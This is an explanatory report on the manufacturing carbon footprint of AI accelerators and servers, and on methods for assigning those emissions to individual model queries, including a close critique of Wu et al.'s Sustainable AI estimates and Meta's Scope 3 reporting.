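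One of their examples estimates the effect of making a Dell server's processors, memory and storage in a country other than Taiwan. Manufacturing emissions for these parts fall from 1,518 kg to 1,018 kg in South Korea (33% less) and to 926 kg in the United States (39% less). These reductions are probably too large, because the tool multiplies all of a part's emissions by the ratio of the two countries' grid carbon intensities, and a cleaner grid doesn't reduce the emissions from escaped gases or purchased materials. In the 6 cm² example above, electricity accounts for 59% of the total, so a grid with 39% lower carbon intensity would reduce the chip's emissions by only about 23%.

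### Google's assessment of five TPUs

Schneider and colleagues knew the area of each chip, its manufacturing process and yield, the country where it was made, and how much of the fluorinated gas the factory destroyed. They entered these details into imec.netzero, a "virtual fab" from the Belgian semiconductor research centre imec. The tool simulates a large chip factory step by step, using the recipe for each process and data on the machines that carry it out.

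For heatsinks, circuit boards and cases, the team combined Google's parts lists with data from suppliers and commercial LCA databases. When the records were incomplete, they took the hardware apart to check what was in it.

The table shows their results for five kinds of TPU, assuming each is used for six years. Each figure covers one TPU and its share of the host computer and the data centre building.

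| Lifetime emissions per TPU (kg of CO2e) | v4i | v5e | v6e | v4 | v5p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre construction | 59 | 59 | 109 | 117 | 218 |
| Making and transporting the host | 119 | 106 | 260 | 210 | 299 |
| Making and transporting the TPU | 208 | 238 | 323 | 366 | 585 |
| **Embodied total** | **386** | **402** | **692** | **693** | **1,101** |
| Operational, market-based | 1,166 | 1,154 | 2,141 | 2,301 | 4,288 |
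| Operational, location-based | 3,137 | 3,104 | 5,759 | 6,187 | 11,532 |

Some columns differ from their totals by 1 kg because of rounding. The TPU rows cover the chip's share of its whole tray, including the circuit board and cooling parts.

For the v6e, which Google released in 2024, the TPU accounts for 323 kg of the 692 kg of embodied emissions, the host for 260 kg and the building for 109 kg. An estimate that covered only the TPU would miss more than half of the total.

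Much of the host's footprint comes from ordinary memory. A v5e host has 512 GB and a v6e host has 1,536 GB, which is the main reason manufacturing emissions per TPU nearly doubled from v5e to v6e. Across the five machines, memory in the host and the TPUs accounts for about 38% of manufacturing emissions on average.

Emissions don't always rise in proportion to memory capacity. The v5p has three times as much high-bandwidth memory as the v4, but the emissions from making it are only 95% higher. The newer memory stores more data on the same area of silicon.

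Each TPU's share of the building's embodied emissions depends on electricity use. The v5p and v6e machines draw almost the same power, about 2,175 watts, but the v5p machine contains four TPUs and the v6e machine contains eight. Each v5p is therefore assigned about twice as much of the building's emissions as each v6e, even though it doesn't take up twice the floor space.

The team calculated the operational totals by measuring the average power of the machines in Google's data centres over a representative month and extending it to six years. They applied Google's PUE of 1.10 and its 2023 emission factors. If the grids get cleaner during those six years, the true operational totals will be lower, but the emissions from making the machines have already occurred.

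Google's assessment is the most detailed for AI accelerators, but outsiders can't fully check it because Google doesn't publish several of the inputs, including the chip areas of its newer TPUs.

### Taking an A100 apart

In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) used broken Nvidia A100 cards from cloud providers because they didn't have a manufacturer's records. The A100, released in 2020, was for several years the most common GPU for training AI models.

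The team separated the card into its components and weighed them. They dissolved the packaging of some chips in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside. To identify the metals in the components, they ground the parts to powder, dissolved it in acids and analysed the light the atoms gave off when heated.

Making one GPU card causes an estimated 127.6 kg of emissions up to the factory gate. Disposal and air freight to the data centre bring the total to 141 kg. The GPU chip, which in this study includes the high-bandwidth memory, causes about 81% of the emissions up to the factory gate. The circuit board causes about 6% and the copper heatsink about 4%.

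A teardown shows what a card contains, but not how much electricity the fab used or how much gas escaped. To account for these, Falk and colleagues multiplied the area of the silicon by emission factors from Negaoctet, a commercial database. The chemical analysis raised the climate estimate by only 1.8%, but it raised the estimate for the depletion of metals and minerals by about a third.

The choice of database mattered far more. When the team used imec.netzero data for the GPU chip, the chip's estimated climate impact changed by around 50%, or about 50 kg per card. That is more than the combined emissions of the circuit board, heatsink and all other components, so the 127.6 kg figure is much less precise than it looks.

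Falk and colleagues estimate about 104 kg for the A100's processor and memory, about three times the 32 kg in the ACT example. The A100 has a larger processor and 40 GB of memory instead of 32 GB, but these differences explain only part of the gap. ACT's published ranges may therefore be too low for AI accelerators, or the Negaoctet factors may be too high.

### Nvidia's own footprints

In 2025, Nvidia published carbon footprints for two products. According to the *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, making one HGX H100 baseboard emits 1,312 kg of CO2 equivalent. A baseboard is a large circuit board that carries eight GPUs, the chips that connect them and their cooling parts. Nvidia gives 2,274 kg for the newer HGX B200, which also has eight GPUs.

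| Emissions up to the factory gate (kg of CO2e) | HGX H100 | HGX B200 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 546 | 1,123 |
| Processors and other chips | 332 | 643 |
| Cooling parts | 230 | 267 |
| Everything else, including assembly | 204 | 241 |
| **Total for eight GPUs** | **1,312** | **2,274** |
| **Per GPU** | **164** | **284** |

Nvidia's figure of 1,312 kg covers a baseboard with eight H100s, or 164 kg for each one. Using 164 kg for an H100 in a data centre would leave out much of the hardware, because a working server also needs central processors, ordinary memory, storage, power supplies and a case. The figure also excludes delivery to the customer, disposal and the data centre building.

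Memory is the largest source of emissions in both products. The H100 has 80 GB per GPU and the B200 has 180 GB, so memory's footprint works out to about 0.85 and 0.78 kg per gigabyte, respectively. Both exceed ACT's maximum of 0.6 kg, which supports the idea that ACT's ranges are too low for high-bandwidth memory.

The consultancy WSP carried out the assessments, and a third party reviewed them against the ISO standard for product carbon footprints. Nvidia says it collected data from suppliers for components that make up more than 90% of each board's weight. But weight is a poor guide to emissions, because heatsinks are heavy and the silicon that causes most of the emissions weighs very little. Nvidia lists the GPU and networking chips among the components with supplier data but doesn't mention memory by name.

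Nvidia also reports that the B200 board has 24% lower embodied emissions per unit of computing than the H100 board, at 0.50 g instead of 0.66 g per 10¹⁸ operations. These figures match about four years of nonstop use at the top speeds listed on the datasheets, but chips in real data centres do much less work than that. Google's equivalent figure for the TPU v6e is 38 g, which includes the host and the building and is based on the work its machines did, at about a tenth of their top speed. Nvidia's figures are therefore reasonable for comparing its two boards if both run at the same fraction of their top speed, but 0.50 g is far too low for estimating the emissions of a real workload.

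### Is 150 kg per accelerator a good estimate?

Before these assessments came out, researchers often assumed that making one accelerator emitted 150 kg. Falk and colleagues trace the number to a 2021 article by Benjamin Davy about Amazon's cloud servers. Luccioni and colleagues later used it to estimate the emissions from training BLOOM, an open language model. Schneider and colleagues point out that Davy called the number an "arbitrary carbon footprint value".

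The newer estimates can be compared with it, provided that the differences in system boundary are kept in mind.

| Estimate | Emissions per accelerator (kg of CO2e) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Older proxy | 150 | One GPU |
| A100, Falk and colleagues | 128 | One card, up to the factory gate |
| H100, Nvidia | 164 | One-eighth of a baseboard, up to the factory gate |
| B200, Nvidia | 284 | One-eighth of a baseboard, up to the factory gate |
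| Five TPUs, Schneider and colleagues | 208–585 | Share of the TPU tray, including transport |
| Five TPUs, Schneider and colleagues | 386–1,101 | Share of the TPU tray, host and building, including transport |

Falk and colleagues conclude that 150 kg was a reasonable assumption for the A100, and it is also close to Nvidia's figure for the H100. This agreement is mostly luck, since the number was arbitrary. For the newer B200, 150 kg is only about half of Nvidia's figure.

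Using the proxy for everything an accelerator needs can also be misleading. For a TPU v6e, it would cover less than a quarter of the embodied total. Luccioni and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a separate estimate for the server. In their 2022 study of Meta's AI systems, Wu and colleagues based their proxy for a whole GPU server on an Apple desktop computer.

Some of the gap between the TPUs and the Nvidia GPUs comes from transport. Making a v5e tray causes 747 kg of emissions, or about 187 kg for each of its four TPUs. Transport raises the total per TPU to 238 kg, because the trays travel by air. Nvidia's figure excludes delivery of the finished board. It includes transport of materials to the factory, which adds only 0.4%.

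### The main uncertainties

Google's and Nvidia's assessments and the latest version of ACT all rely on imec.netzero for emissions from chip fabrication, so they are less independent than they appear. If imec's virtual fab overestimates or underestimates the electricity or gas that real fabs use, all three will be wrong in the same direction. Falk and colleagues used a different database for their main result and found a 50% change when they switched to imec's, which is the best available indication of how large such an error could be.

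Estimates with similar totals can also differ widely on individual parts. The A100 and H100 estimates differ by less than 40 kg per GPU, but Nvidia attributes about 29 kg per H100 to cooling parts, while Falk and colleagues attribute about 5 kg to the A100's heatsink. The H100 board's cooling parts also cool the chips that connect its GPUs, which may explain part of the difference.

It is also uncertain where the factories get their electricity. Greenpeace's *NVIDIA's FY2026 sustainability report reveals Scope 3 emissions have nearly tripled* puts the renewable share at about 24% for the top 20 manufacturing suppliers in East Asia, based on their answers to a disclosure questionnaire. This is close to the 25% that ACT assumes by default. But 24% is an average, and the factory that made a particular chip could have a much higher or lower share. The question of how to count clean-power contracts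 also applies to factories.

Estimates for the rest of the server vary even more than those for accelerators. Schneider and colleagues cite a review of six public LCAs of servers, in which embodied emissions ranged from 423 kg to 15,593 kg. Part of this range reflects real differences between servers, which vary greatly in how much memory and storage they contain. An analyst who picks a published server at random to represent an AI host could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

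Published footprints are lagging behind new hardware. In its sustainability report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia promotes its new Vera Rubin systems, but the embodied emissions figure in the highlights still compares the H100 with the B200. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a footprint for Vera Rubin, or for the Blackwell systems that connect 72 GPUs and 36 central processors in one liquid-cooled design. Multiplying the B200's 284 kg by 72 would give about 20 tonnes for the GPUs but leave out the central processors, the racks and much of the cooling and network equipment.

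## How is a share of manufacturing assigned to one query?

Analysts first spread a server's embodied emissions over its lifetime, a step known as amortisation. They then estimate how much of that lifetime, and how much of the server, each query used:

Embodied emissions per query = embodied total × (machine time used ÷ machine lifetime) × share of the machine ÷ queries served in that time

Schneider and colleagues estimate 692 kg of embodied emissions for Google's TPU v6e, including its share of the host and the building. Spread over six years, or 52,560 hours, that is about 13.2 g per hour. If the TPU answers an average of 1,200 queries per hour, each query's share is 0.011 g.

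The assumed 1,200 prompts an hour is plausible. A v6e and its share of the host and cooling draw about 300 watts, which is enough for 1,250 prompts an hour at 0.24 Wh each, Google's median for a Gemini prompt. The real number is probably lower, because the mean prompt probably uses more energy than the median one.

This method divides emissions that have already happened among queries. It doesn't show whether one more query would lead anyone to make more hardware, so some people argue that emissions from past manufacturing should count as zero.

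### The Software Carbon Intensity standard

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* turns this method into a formal rule. The Foundation is an industry group whose steering members include Google, Microsoft and Siemens. ISO/IEC (2024) published the specification as an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024. Its main formula is:

SCI = (O + M) per R

O is the operational emissions, M is the software's share of the embodied emissions, and R is the functional unit, which could be one request to a model. The formula for M is:

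M = TE × TS × RS

TE is the total embodied emissions of the hardware. TS, the time share, is the time the software reserves the hardware divided by the hardware's expected lifespan. RS, the resource share, is the fraction of the machine that the software reserves during that time. In the specification's example, a machine has embodied emissions of 1,000 kg and a lifespan of four years, so reserving it for an hour accounts for about 28 g. If the software reserved only one of eight GPUs in the machine, the resource share would be one-eighth and M would be about 3.6 g.

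Both shares depend on what the software reserves, even if it uses less. A company that reserves a GPU for a day and runs it for an hour has to count the whole day.

The standard lets the analyst choose the resource, and suggests virtual CPUs for cloud computing. Virtual CPUs are a poor measure for an AI server because the accelerators do most of the computation. *EcoServe* (2025) measured average CPU utilisation of about 6% per core in a server running a language model. The number of accelerators or the amount of accelerator memory reserved would be a better measure of a model's share of the server.

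SCI also excludes market-based measures from both O and M, so clean-power certificates bought by a cloud company or a chip factory can't lower the score.

The Green Software Foundation ratified an extension called SCI for AI in December 2025, according to its *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*. The extension defines a provider score, which covers developing, training and deploying a model, and a consumer score, which covers inference and monitoring. It also sets out functional units for AI, such as tokens for language models.

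The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* announces no new rule for embodied emissions, but the extension builds on the SCI standard, which requires an estimate of embodied emissions for all hardware within the boundary. The consumer score should therefore presumably include the manufacture of the servers that answer requests, although the announcement describes that score as covering "operational impacts", which could suggest electricity alone.

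### Lifetime and utilisation

The 0.011 g in the TPU example depends heavily on the machine's assumed lifetime and utilisation. Utilisation here means the share of its time that the TPU spends answering queries, not how close it runs to its top speed. A chip can be busy all day while doing a tenth of the arithmetic it is capable of.

The table assumes the TPU answers 2,000 queries in a fully busy hour, so at 60% utilisation it answers the 1,200 queries an hour used above.

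| Embodied emissions per query (g) | 30% utilisation | 60% utilisation | 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year lifetime | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 4-year lifetime | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 6-year lifetime | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.007 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, although the hardware and the queries are the same. The three-year figures are about 8% too high and the four-year figures about 5% too high, because the 692 kg includes six years' worth of the building's emissions. If a TPU were retired early, its replacement would use the same space in the building for the remaining years.

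Analysts disagree about how long the hardware lasts. EcoLogits, an open-source tool that estimates the footprint of requests to commercial models, assumes three years, according to *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026). *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (West, Moawad and colleagues, 2025) uses four years for ordinary processors. *When LLMs Slow Down* (2026), a study of students' use of chatbots, uses five, and Schneider and colleagues use six.

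Assuming that a machine runs for six years instead of three halves the estimated embodied emissions per query. Actual emissions per query fall only if the company keeps the machine running for the extra years and continues to give it useful work.

### Who bears the idle hours?

The table above assigns the embodied emissions of idle time to the queries that the service answers. At 30% utilisation, each query's share covers its own time on the TPU and more than twice as much idle time. This seems fair for a commercial service, because users benefit from the spare capacity when traffic is high or a machine fails.

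An analyst can instead count only the time the hardware spends on each query, but the shares then add up to less than the hardware's total embodied emissions. If a TPU is busy 60% of the time, 40% of its embodied emissions aren't assigned to any query. A company that used this method for all its services would account for only part of the embodied emissions of the hardware it bought.

The French cloud company Scaleway calculates emissions differently for the reserved and shared versions of the same product. According to its *Generative APIs footprint calculation*, a customer who reserves GPU servers for a model is responsible for their full impact, even when they are idle. For customers who share servers and pay per request, Scaleway divides a server's manufacturing emissions and power use per second by the number of tokens it processes per second in a benchmark. The published calculation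 for shared servers doesn't mention idle time. A customer who moved from a lightly used reserved server to the shared service could therefore see a large fall in reported emissions, partly because idle hours were no longer counted.

A method could also assign more of the manufacturing emissions to queries at busy times, because peak demand determines how many machines a company needs. A query at 3 a.m. may run on a machine that would otherwise be idle. The methods described here don't account for the time of day, so queries that use the same amount of machine time get the same share.

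### Time, computation or energy

Analysts most often divide embodied emissions among jobs according to machine time, but they can also use the amount of arithmetic or electricity each job requires. If every job used the hardware in the same way, all three methods would produce the same shares.

Dividing embodied emissions by time can give very different shares from dividing them by energy, as Morrison and colleagues' data on Olmo 3 show. In the last stage of training one of the models, the GPUs that generated text used 3,575 kWh of electricity. The GPUs that updated the model, which mostly waited for text, used 768 kWh over the same number of GPU-hours. Each group would be assigned half of the embodied emissions if they were divided by time, but the GPUs that generated text would be assigned 82% if they were divided by energy.

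Time is the better basis in this case. The waiting GPUs weren't available for other work, so the project needed them as much as it needed the busy ones.

Assigning manufacturing emissions by energy use can also reward a change that increases them. Suppose an operator limits its chips to 80% of their usual power, and each answer takes 10% longer. The energy per query falls by 12%, and so does an energy-based share of manufacturing. But the operator now needs about 10% more chips to handle the same traffic. A time-based share would rise by 10%, which matches the extra hardware.

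Schneider and colleagues use computation to compare chips, but it works less well for assigning manufacturing emissions to individual queries. If two answers require the same arithmetic, the one run in a smaller batch takes up a larger share of the accelerator.

Manufacturing emissions are hardest to assign to requests that occupy memory but need little computation. For example, a chatbot can store the model's intermediate results from a long conversation so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again when the user returns. The stored data take up space between messages, even though nothing is being computed.

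In *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2025) assign embodied emissions to saved data based on how much storage it occupies and for how long. They estimate that making 16 terabytes of solid-state storage causes up to 480 kg of emissions, or 30 kg per terabyte. Over the five-year lifetime they assume for the storage, that is about 0.7 g per terabyte-hour.

For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, they report that saving 1,000 tokens of text for each of a million prompts takes more than 300 terabytes. At that rate, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 30 gigabytes. Keeping that data for an hour accounts for about 0.02 g of manufacturing emissions, roughly twice the 0.011 g per query in the TPU example. An allocation based on computation would assign no emissions to that hour.

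Tian and colleagues count only the storage the service has reserved at the time. They designed a system that shrinks the reserved space when saving text would cause more emissions than it avoids. This immediately reduces the service's share of embodied emissions, but total emissions fall only if other customers use the freed space and the cloud company buys fewer drives as a result.

Dividing a whole server's embodied emissions by energy use has a similar weakness. *EcoServe* found that GPUs use most of an AI server's power, while the host system, which includes memory, storage and circuit boards, accounts for most of the embodied emissions. A job that mainly fills the host's memory would therefore get too small a share. It is more accurate to treat the parts separately, dividing the accelerators' emissions by time and those of the memory and storage by both time and space.

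### How EcoLogits does it

*EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) describes a tool for people who send requests to commercial models and can't measure the servers. Its estimates include the electricity used and the raw materials, manufacture and transport of the hardware, but not disposal, training, networks or users' devices.

*Toward a Sustainable Software Architecture Community* (2026), which used EcoLogits to estimate emissions from AI use at a research conference, gives a simple formula for a request's share of embodied emissions. It multiplies the server's embodied emissions by the fraction of the server's lifetime that the request used. EcoLogits also has to estimate how many GPUs the model needs and how many requests share them.

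Vartziotis and colleagues list the values that version 0.11.1 of the software uses. Making a server without its GPUs causes 5,700 kg of emissions, and each GPU adds 273 kg. The software estimates the number of GPUs from the memory needed to hold the model's parameters, and assumes 64 requests run together in a batch.

Consider a model with 200 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter and with a 20% margin, it needs 480 gigabytes of memory. Six GPUs with 80 gigabytes each would be enough, but the software rounds up to the next power of two, which gives eight GPUs, or one full server. The calculation for an answer that takes ten seconds is then:

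1. The server and its eight GPUs have embodied emissions of 5,700 + 8 × 273 = 7,884 kg.
2. Three years is about 94.6 million seconds, so the server's emissions come to 0.083 g per second, or 0.83 g for ten seconds.
3. Dividing by the 64 requests in the batch gives 0.013 g per request.

The result is close to the 0.011 g in the TPU example, but the two calculations differ in ways that partly cancel out. EcoLogits assigns about 38 g per hour to each GPU and its share of the server, nearly three times the 13.2 g for the TPU, mostly because it assumes a shorter lifetime. But it counts only the time spent generating an answer and leaves out idle capacity, which lowers its result.

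Batch size has an even larger effect. With 16 requests per batch instead of 64, and the same ten seconds per answer, the share would be 0.052 g. A fixed batch size is unrealistic for long conversations, because each one takes up GPU memory while the model writes its answer.

Vartziotis and colleagues recorded ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A typical request generated 389 tokens but also used about 153,000 tokens of saved text. If the model needed as much memory per token as Llama 3 70B, each request would take up about 46 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs would have room for only about ten such requests after loading the model, so each would account for about a tenth of the server rather than a sixty-fourth. Anthropic's models may need much less memory per token, but the example shows why EcoLogits could assign too little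 manufacturing to programming assistants.

### The 0.013 kg per GPU-hour figure

Morrison and colleagues applied a simpler method to the hardware used to develop Olmo 3. They multiplied the number of GPU-hours by 0.013 kg, a figure that assumes the hardware lasts four years. This gave 172 tonnes of embodied emissions, out of a total of about 4,251 tonnes.

The hourly figure comes from Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. They took an estimate of 3,700 kg for a server with eight GPUs from Luccioni and colleagues' study of BLOOM, which works out at 463 kg per GPU. Dividing by the 35,040 hours in four years gives 13.2 g per hour. (The paper also gives 0.013 kg per GPU for mining rare earth metals, but that is a total for the whole GPU and has nothing to do with the hourly figure.)

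The TPU v6e's figure is coincidentally also 13.2 g per hour. Its embodied total is larger and includes part of a building, but is spread over a longer lifetime. Using EcoLogits' manufacturing figures and a four-year lifetime would give about 28 g per hour.

In the Olmo 3 study, the researchers call their embodied estimates "rough approximations". One reason for caution is that they seem to have assigned half an AMD MI250X chip the same embodied emissions per hour as a complete Nvidia H100 and its share of a server. The 172 tonnes match 0.013 kg multiplied by all 13.2 million GPU-hours in the study. About 4.9 million of those hours were on MI250X chips, and the researchers counted each half of a chip as a separate GPU.

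The figure covers hardware used to develop a model, so it isn't an estimate for a query. To add development to a query's footprint, an analyst would have to divide the 172 tonnes by the number of queries the models will ever answer. Each query would be assigned 0.017 g if the total were ten billion, or 0.17 g if it were one billion. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* describes the same problem with training emissions in general, and notes that different methods can change the result per request by a factor of ten.

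### What outsiders can find out

A user can time an answer and count its tokens, but most of the other inputs depend on how the company runs its service.

| Input | What an outsider can find out | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied total | Published estimates for some accelerators and servers | Which hardware it uses, and sometimes the suppliers' data |
| Lifetime | A typical range, such as three to six years | When it retires its machines |
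| Time per query | The response time, which may include waiting | How long the hardware worked on the query |
| Share of the machine | A guess based on the model's estimated size | The number of accelerators and the batch size |
| Idle time | Very little | Utilisation and spare capacity |

Rincé and Banse acknowledge that they have to make "educated guesses" about the size of proprietary models and the hardware that runs them. For open models, outsiders know the number of parameters but not the batch size or how busy a company's servers are.

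If a provider publishes its energy use per query, an outsider can avoid some of these guesses by dividing the hardware's manufacturing emissions by the energy it uses over its lifetime. A TPU v6e and its share of the host and cooling use about 15,700 kWh over six years. Dividing the 692 kg of embodied emissions by this energy gives 44 g per kWh. For a Gemini prompt that uses 0.24 Wh, the share is 0.011 g, close to the 0.010 g that Google added for Scopes 1 and 3. Both numbers rely on Google's own hardware assessment, so the match doesn't confirm the assessment.

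This shortcut is much less reliable if the energy figure is also an estimate. For the typical Claude Code request, EcoLogits estimates 0.71 Wh, while Vartziotis and colleagues' own model, which includes the energy needed to reread saved text, estimates 11.5 Wh. Nobody has checked either model against measurements for such long conversations. At 44 g per kWh, the request's share of manufacturing would be 0.03 g using the EcoLogits estimate and 0.5 g using the other.

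## What did Wu et al. find, and what does their paper support?

*Sustainable AI* (2021), by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta), gives the best-known estimate of how AI's emissions split between operational and embodied. The team had data on the models behind the company's products. They revised the paper for the 2022 MLSys conference on machine learning systems, and the two versions differ in a few places that affect how people should cite it.

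### Six models at Facebook

Wu and colleagues studied six models that Facebook used in its products. One translated text, and the other five recommended and ranked content. Together they accounted for most of Facebook's inference computing.

To estimate operational emissions, the team measured the energy each model used. They applied a PUE of 1.1 and location-based carbon intensities, so Facebook's purchases of clean power don't lower the result. They then divided the emissions among inference, offline training and online training. Offline training covers experiments and training on past data, while online training keeps a recommendation model up to date with recent data.

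Inference caused 65% of the translation model's operational emissions and about half of the recommendation models'. Wu et al. counted inference only over the offline training period, so a model that stayed in service long after training would have a larger inference share.

Readers could confuse these with two other figures for inference in the paper. The first comes from a breakdown of one recommendation model's energy use, with 31% going to storing and processing data, 29% to experiments and training, and 40% to inference. The second is inference's share of the power capacity of Facebook's AI infrastructure, about 70%, which is a measure of equipment, not emissions.

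All of the paper's emissions results are totals for a model. Facebook's models made trillions of predictions a day, but the team didn't calculate emissions per prediction.

### An embodied estimate borrowed from a desktop computer

Wu et al. had no life cycle assessment of Facebook's AI servers, so they assumed that making a GPU system caused the same emissions as making an Apple Mac Pro desktop with a 28-core processor and two AMD GPUs. Apple's figure was 2,000 kg. For servers without GPUs, they assumed half as much, 1,000 kg.

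They divided these emissions among the models by machine time, assuming that servers last three to five years and average 30–60% utilisation. Their formula has no term for utilisation, and the paper doesn't explain how they included it. If they spread the emissions over busy hours only, an hour of work on a GPU system would account for between 76 g (five years at 60%) and 254 g (three years at 30%).

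The paper doesn't report which values in these ranges produced its main result, that embodied emissions are about half of operational ones. If the team used the middle of both ranges, a four-year lifetime and 45% utilisation, then other values in the ranges would put embodied emissions between 23% and 50% of the total. Only the embodied part would change, because the team measured the electricity.

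The 2,000 kg figure is just as uncertain. It may be too low, since a Mac Pro with two GPUs has far less hardware than a typical AI server with eight. Luccioni and colleagues used 3,700 kg for an eight-GPU server, and EcoLogits uses 7,884 kg. Doubling the 2,000 kg figure for the systems in Facebook's data centres would make embodied emissions about half of the total, and halving it would make them about a fifth. The estimate also leaves out the data centre building.

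Wu and colleagues added a footnote to the 2022 version, acknowledging that the analysis should ideally use life cycle assessments of AI hardware, but that few existed for GPUs and other accelerators. Google's and Nvidia's assessments came three years later.

### The 30/70 split

Wu and colleagues give their main result in two ways. They put manufacturing emissions at roughly 50% of operational emissions in a chart caption, and describe a split of roughly 30% embodied and 70% operational in the text.

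The 50% figure and the 30/70 split agree, because the first compares embodied emissions with operational emissions and the second compares them with the total. If a model has 100 tonnes of operational emissions and 50 tonnes of embodied emissions, the embodied share of the total is 33%. An exact 30/70 split would mean about 43 tonnes of embodied emissions for every 100 tonnes of operational ones, but both of the paper's figures are rough, so the difference between 43 and 50 tonnes isn't meaningful. It would be a mistake to quote the 50% as the embodied share of the total.

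The paper's split between operational and embodied emissions covers training and inference together. It doesn't give a separate split for inference, which could differ from the one for training. For example, if a model were trained on GPU systems but answered requests on servers without GPUs, the team's method would assign half as much in manufacturing emissions to each inference server as to each training system. Electricity use would differ too, so it isn't clear whether training or inference would have the larger embodied share.

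Embodied emissions make up most of the total once the team accounts for Facebook's clean power. The paper gives no percentage for this case, but the team wrote in the 2021 version that renewable energy could halve the translation model's total emissions. If a third of the original total was embodied, halving the total would raise the embodied share to about two-thirds. The other third would be operational, because the team assigned some emissions to renewable energy.

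The 2021 version also has a chart of the translation model's emissions at different levels of GPU utilisation. Operational and embodied emissions both fall as utilisation rises, and the total falls by a factor of three. The operational part falls too because a GPU draws power even when it is idle. (The text describes an increase in utilisation to 80%, but the chart stops at 75%.)

Most of Facebook's research experiments used only 30–50% of the GPUs' capacity, which left plenty of room for improvement. The chart is a reason to keep hardware busy, but it doesn't show that embodied emissions exceed operational emissions. That conclusion depends on the credit for clean power.

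### Why Facebook's Scope 3 share is a different number

Wu and colleagues also argue that embodied emissions matter because more than 50% of Facebook's emissions were in Scope 3. The percentage is correct, but it is weak evidence about AI hardware.

The table shows Facebook's emissions for 2020, the latest year the paper used. The market-based figures come from Facebook (2021). The location-based figures combine Facebook's total with the Scope 2 figure in Apex's *Independent Limited Assurance Statement*, an outside check of the company's data.

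| Facebook's emissions in 2020 (million tonnes of CO2e) | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Scope 2 | 0.01 | 2.75 |
| Scope 3 | 4.03 | 4.78 |
| **Total** | **4.07** | **7.56** |
| Scope 3 as a share of the total | 99% | 63% |
| Capital goods as a share of the total | 45% | 24% |

Facebook's clean-power purchases cut its Scope 2 emissions almost to zero, which raised the Scope 3 share from 63% to 99%. That share would have risen even if the company had bought no extra servers. The same effect appears in more recent data. Meta (2025) reported 8.15 million tonnes of Scope 3 emissions for 2024. Its Scope 2 emissions were 5.97 million tonnes by the location-based method, but only about 1,400 tonnes by the market-based one.

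Scope 3 also includes much more than AI hardware. In 2020, purchased goods and services made up 46% of Facebook's Scope 3 emissions. According to Meta's *Our Path to Net Zero* (2023), this category includes consultants, food and office supplies. Capital goods made up another 46%, but they include fibre-optic infrastructure and servers that don't run AI. Even if all capital goods had been AI hardware, that hardware would have accounted for only 24% of the company's location-based emissions.

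Some Scope 3 emissions are operational. Apex, for example, lists 0.78 million tonnes of location-based emissions from fuel- and energy-related activities, such as supplying fuel to power stations.

The figures for servers were also rough. According to Facebook's *GHG Accounting Methodology*, the company estimated emissions from purchased goods, and from capital goods other than construction, by multiplying its spending by an industry average for emissions per unit of spending. This method assigns twice the emissions to a server that costs twice as much, even if making it took the same energy and materials.

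Facebook later cut its reported Scope 3 total for 2019 from 5.70 million to 4.08 million tonnes after updating its emission factors and its method for business travel. It raised the 2020 total from 4.03 million to 5.09 million tonnes, according to Meta's *2023 Environmental Data Index* (2023). Meta attributes the increase to newer life cycle data for its data centre hardware and consumer headsets.

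Wu and colleagues' chart of Facebook's emissions makes the problem worse by labelling all of Scope 3 as "Manufacturing". It also appears to show a sixfold jump in manufacturing emissions between 2018 and 2019. Most of the jump probably reflects a change in reporting, because Facebook's Scope 3 figure covered only business travel, commuting and construction before 2019 and every relevant category from 2019 on.

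### "Dominating" or "growing"?

The introduction to the 2021 version describes embodied emissions as "becoming a dominating factor" in AI's environmental impact, which the 2022 version changes to "a growing factor". The softer wording fits the results better because operational emissions are larger than embodied emissions in the location-based split.

The team didn't make this change throughout the paper. The 2022 version still describes manufacturing as the "dominating source" of emissions after accounting for clean power, which is consistent with its results. But in a later passage, the team writes that embodied emissions are becoming the dominating source and doesn't mention this condition. In the 2021 version, the corresponding sentence directly followed one about renewable energy, which made the condition clearer. The team removed the renewable energy sentence along with the utilisation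 chart.

The published paper therefore contains support for either word. Anyone who quotes "dominating" should add that it applies when operational emissions include credit for clean power.

### What the 2024 paper updates

Four Meta researchers from the original team returned to the subject in *Beyond Efficiency* (Wu, Acun and colleagues, 2024). They repeat the earlier study's finding that the translation model's operational emissions are about twice its embodied emissions, so this isn't independent confirmation.

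The 2024 paper puts emissions from training the translation model at 45.2 tonnes and emissions from inference at about twice that. This implies roughly 135 tonnes of operational emissions for training and inference together, and 68 tonnes of embodied emissions.

It also defines embodied emissions more carefully, counting only the part of Scope 3 that comes from building data centres and making hardware, rather than treating all of Scope 3 as manufacturing. According to the paper, this part grew from 41% of Meta's Scope 3 emissions in 2019 to over 60% in 2022.

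These percentages match the capital goods category in Meta's data index, which was 41% in 2019, 49% in 2020, 43% in 2021 and 63% in 2022. Most of the increase came in 2022, when emissions from capital goods more than doubled to 5.35 million tonnes. Meta changed its methods during this period, so the figures for 2019 and 2022 aren't directly comparable.

Wu et al. report that 67.9% of Meta's data centre emissions in 2022 came from construction and hardware manufacturing. They say they counted three Scope 3 categories as embodied: capital goods, upstream transportation, and purchased goods and services. Meta's published data give exactly 67.9% if all three categories are counted in full and compared with the location-based emissions from data centre electricity.

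| Meta in 2022 | Million tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Capital goods | 5.35 |
| Upstream transportation | 0.18 |
| Purchased goods and services | 2.55 |
| Data centre electricity, location-based | 3.82 |

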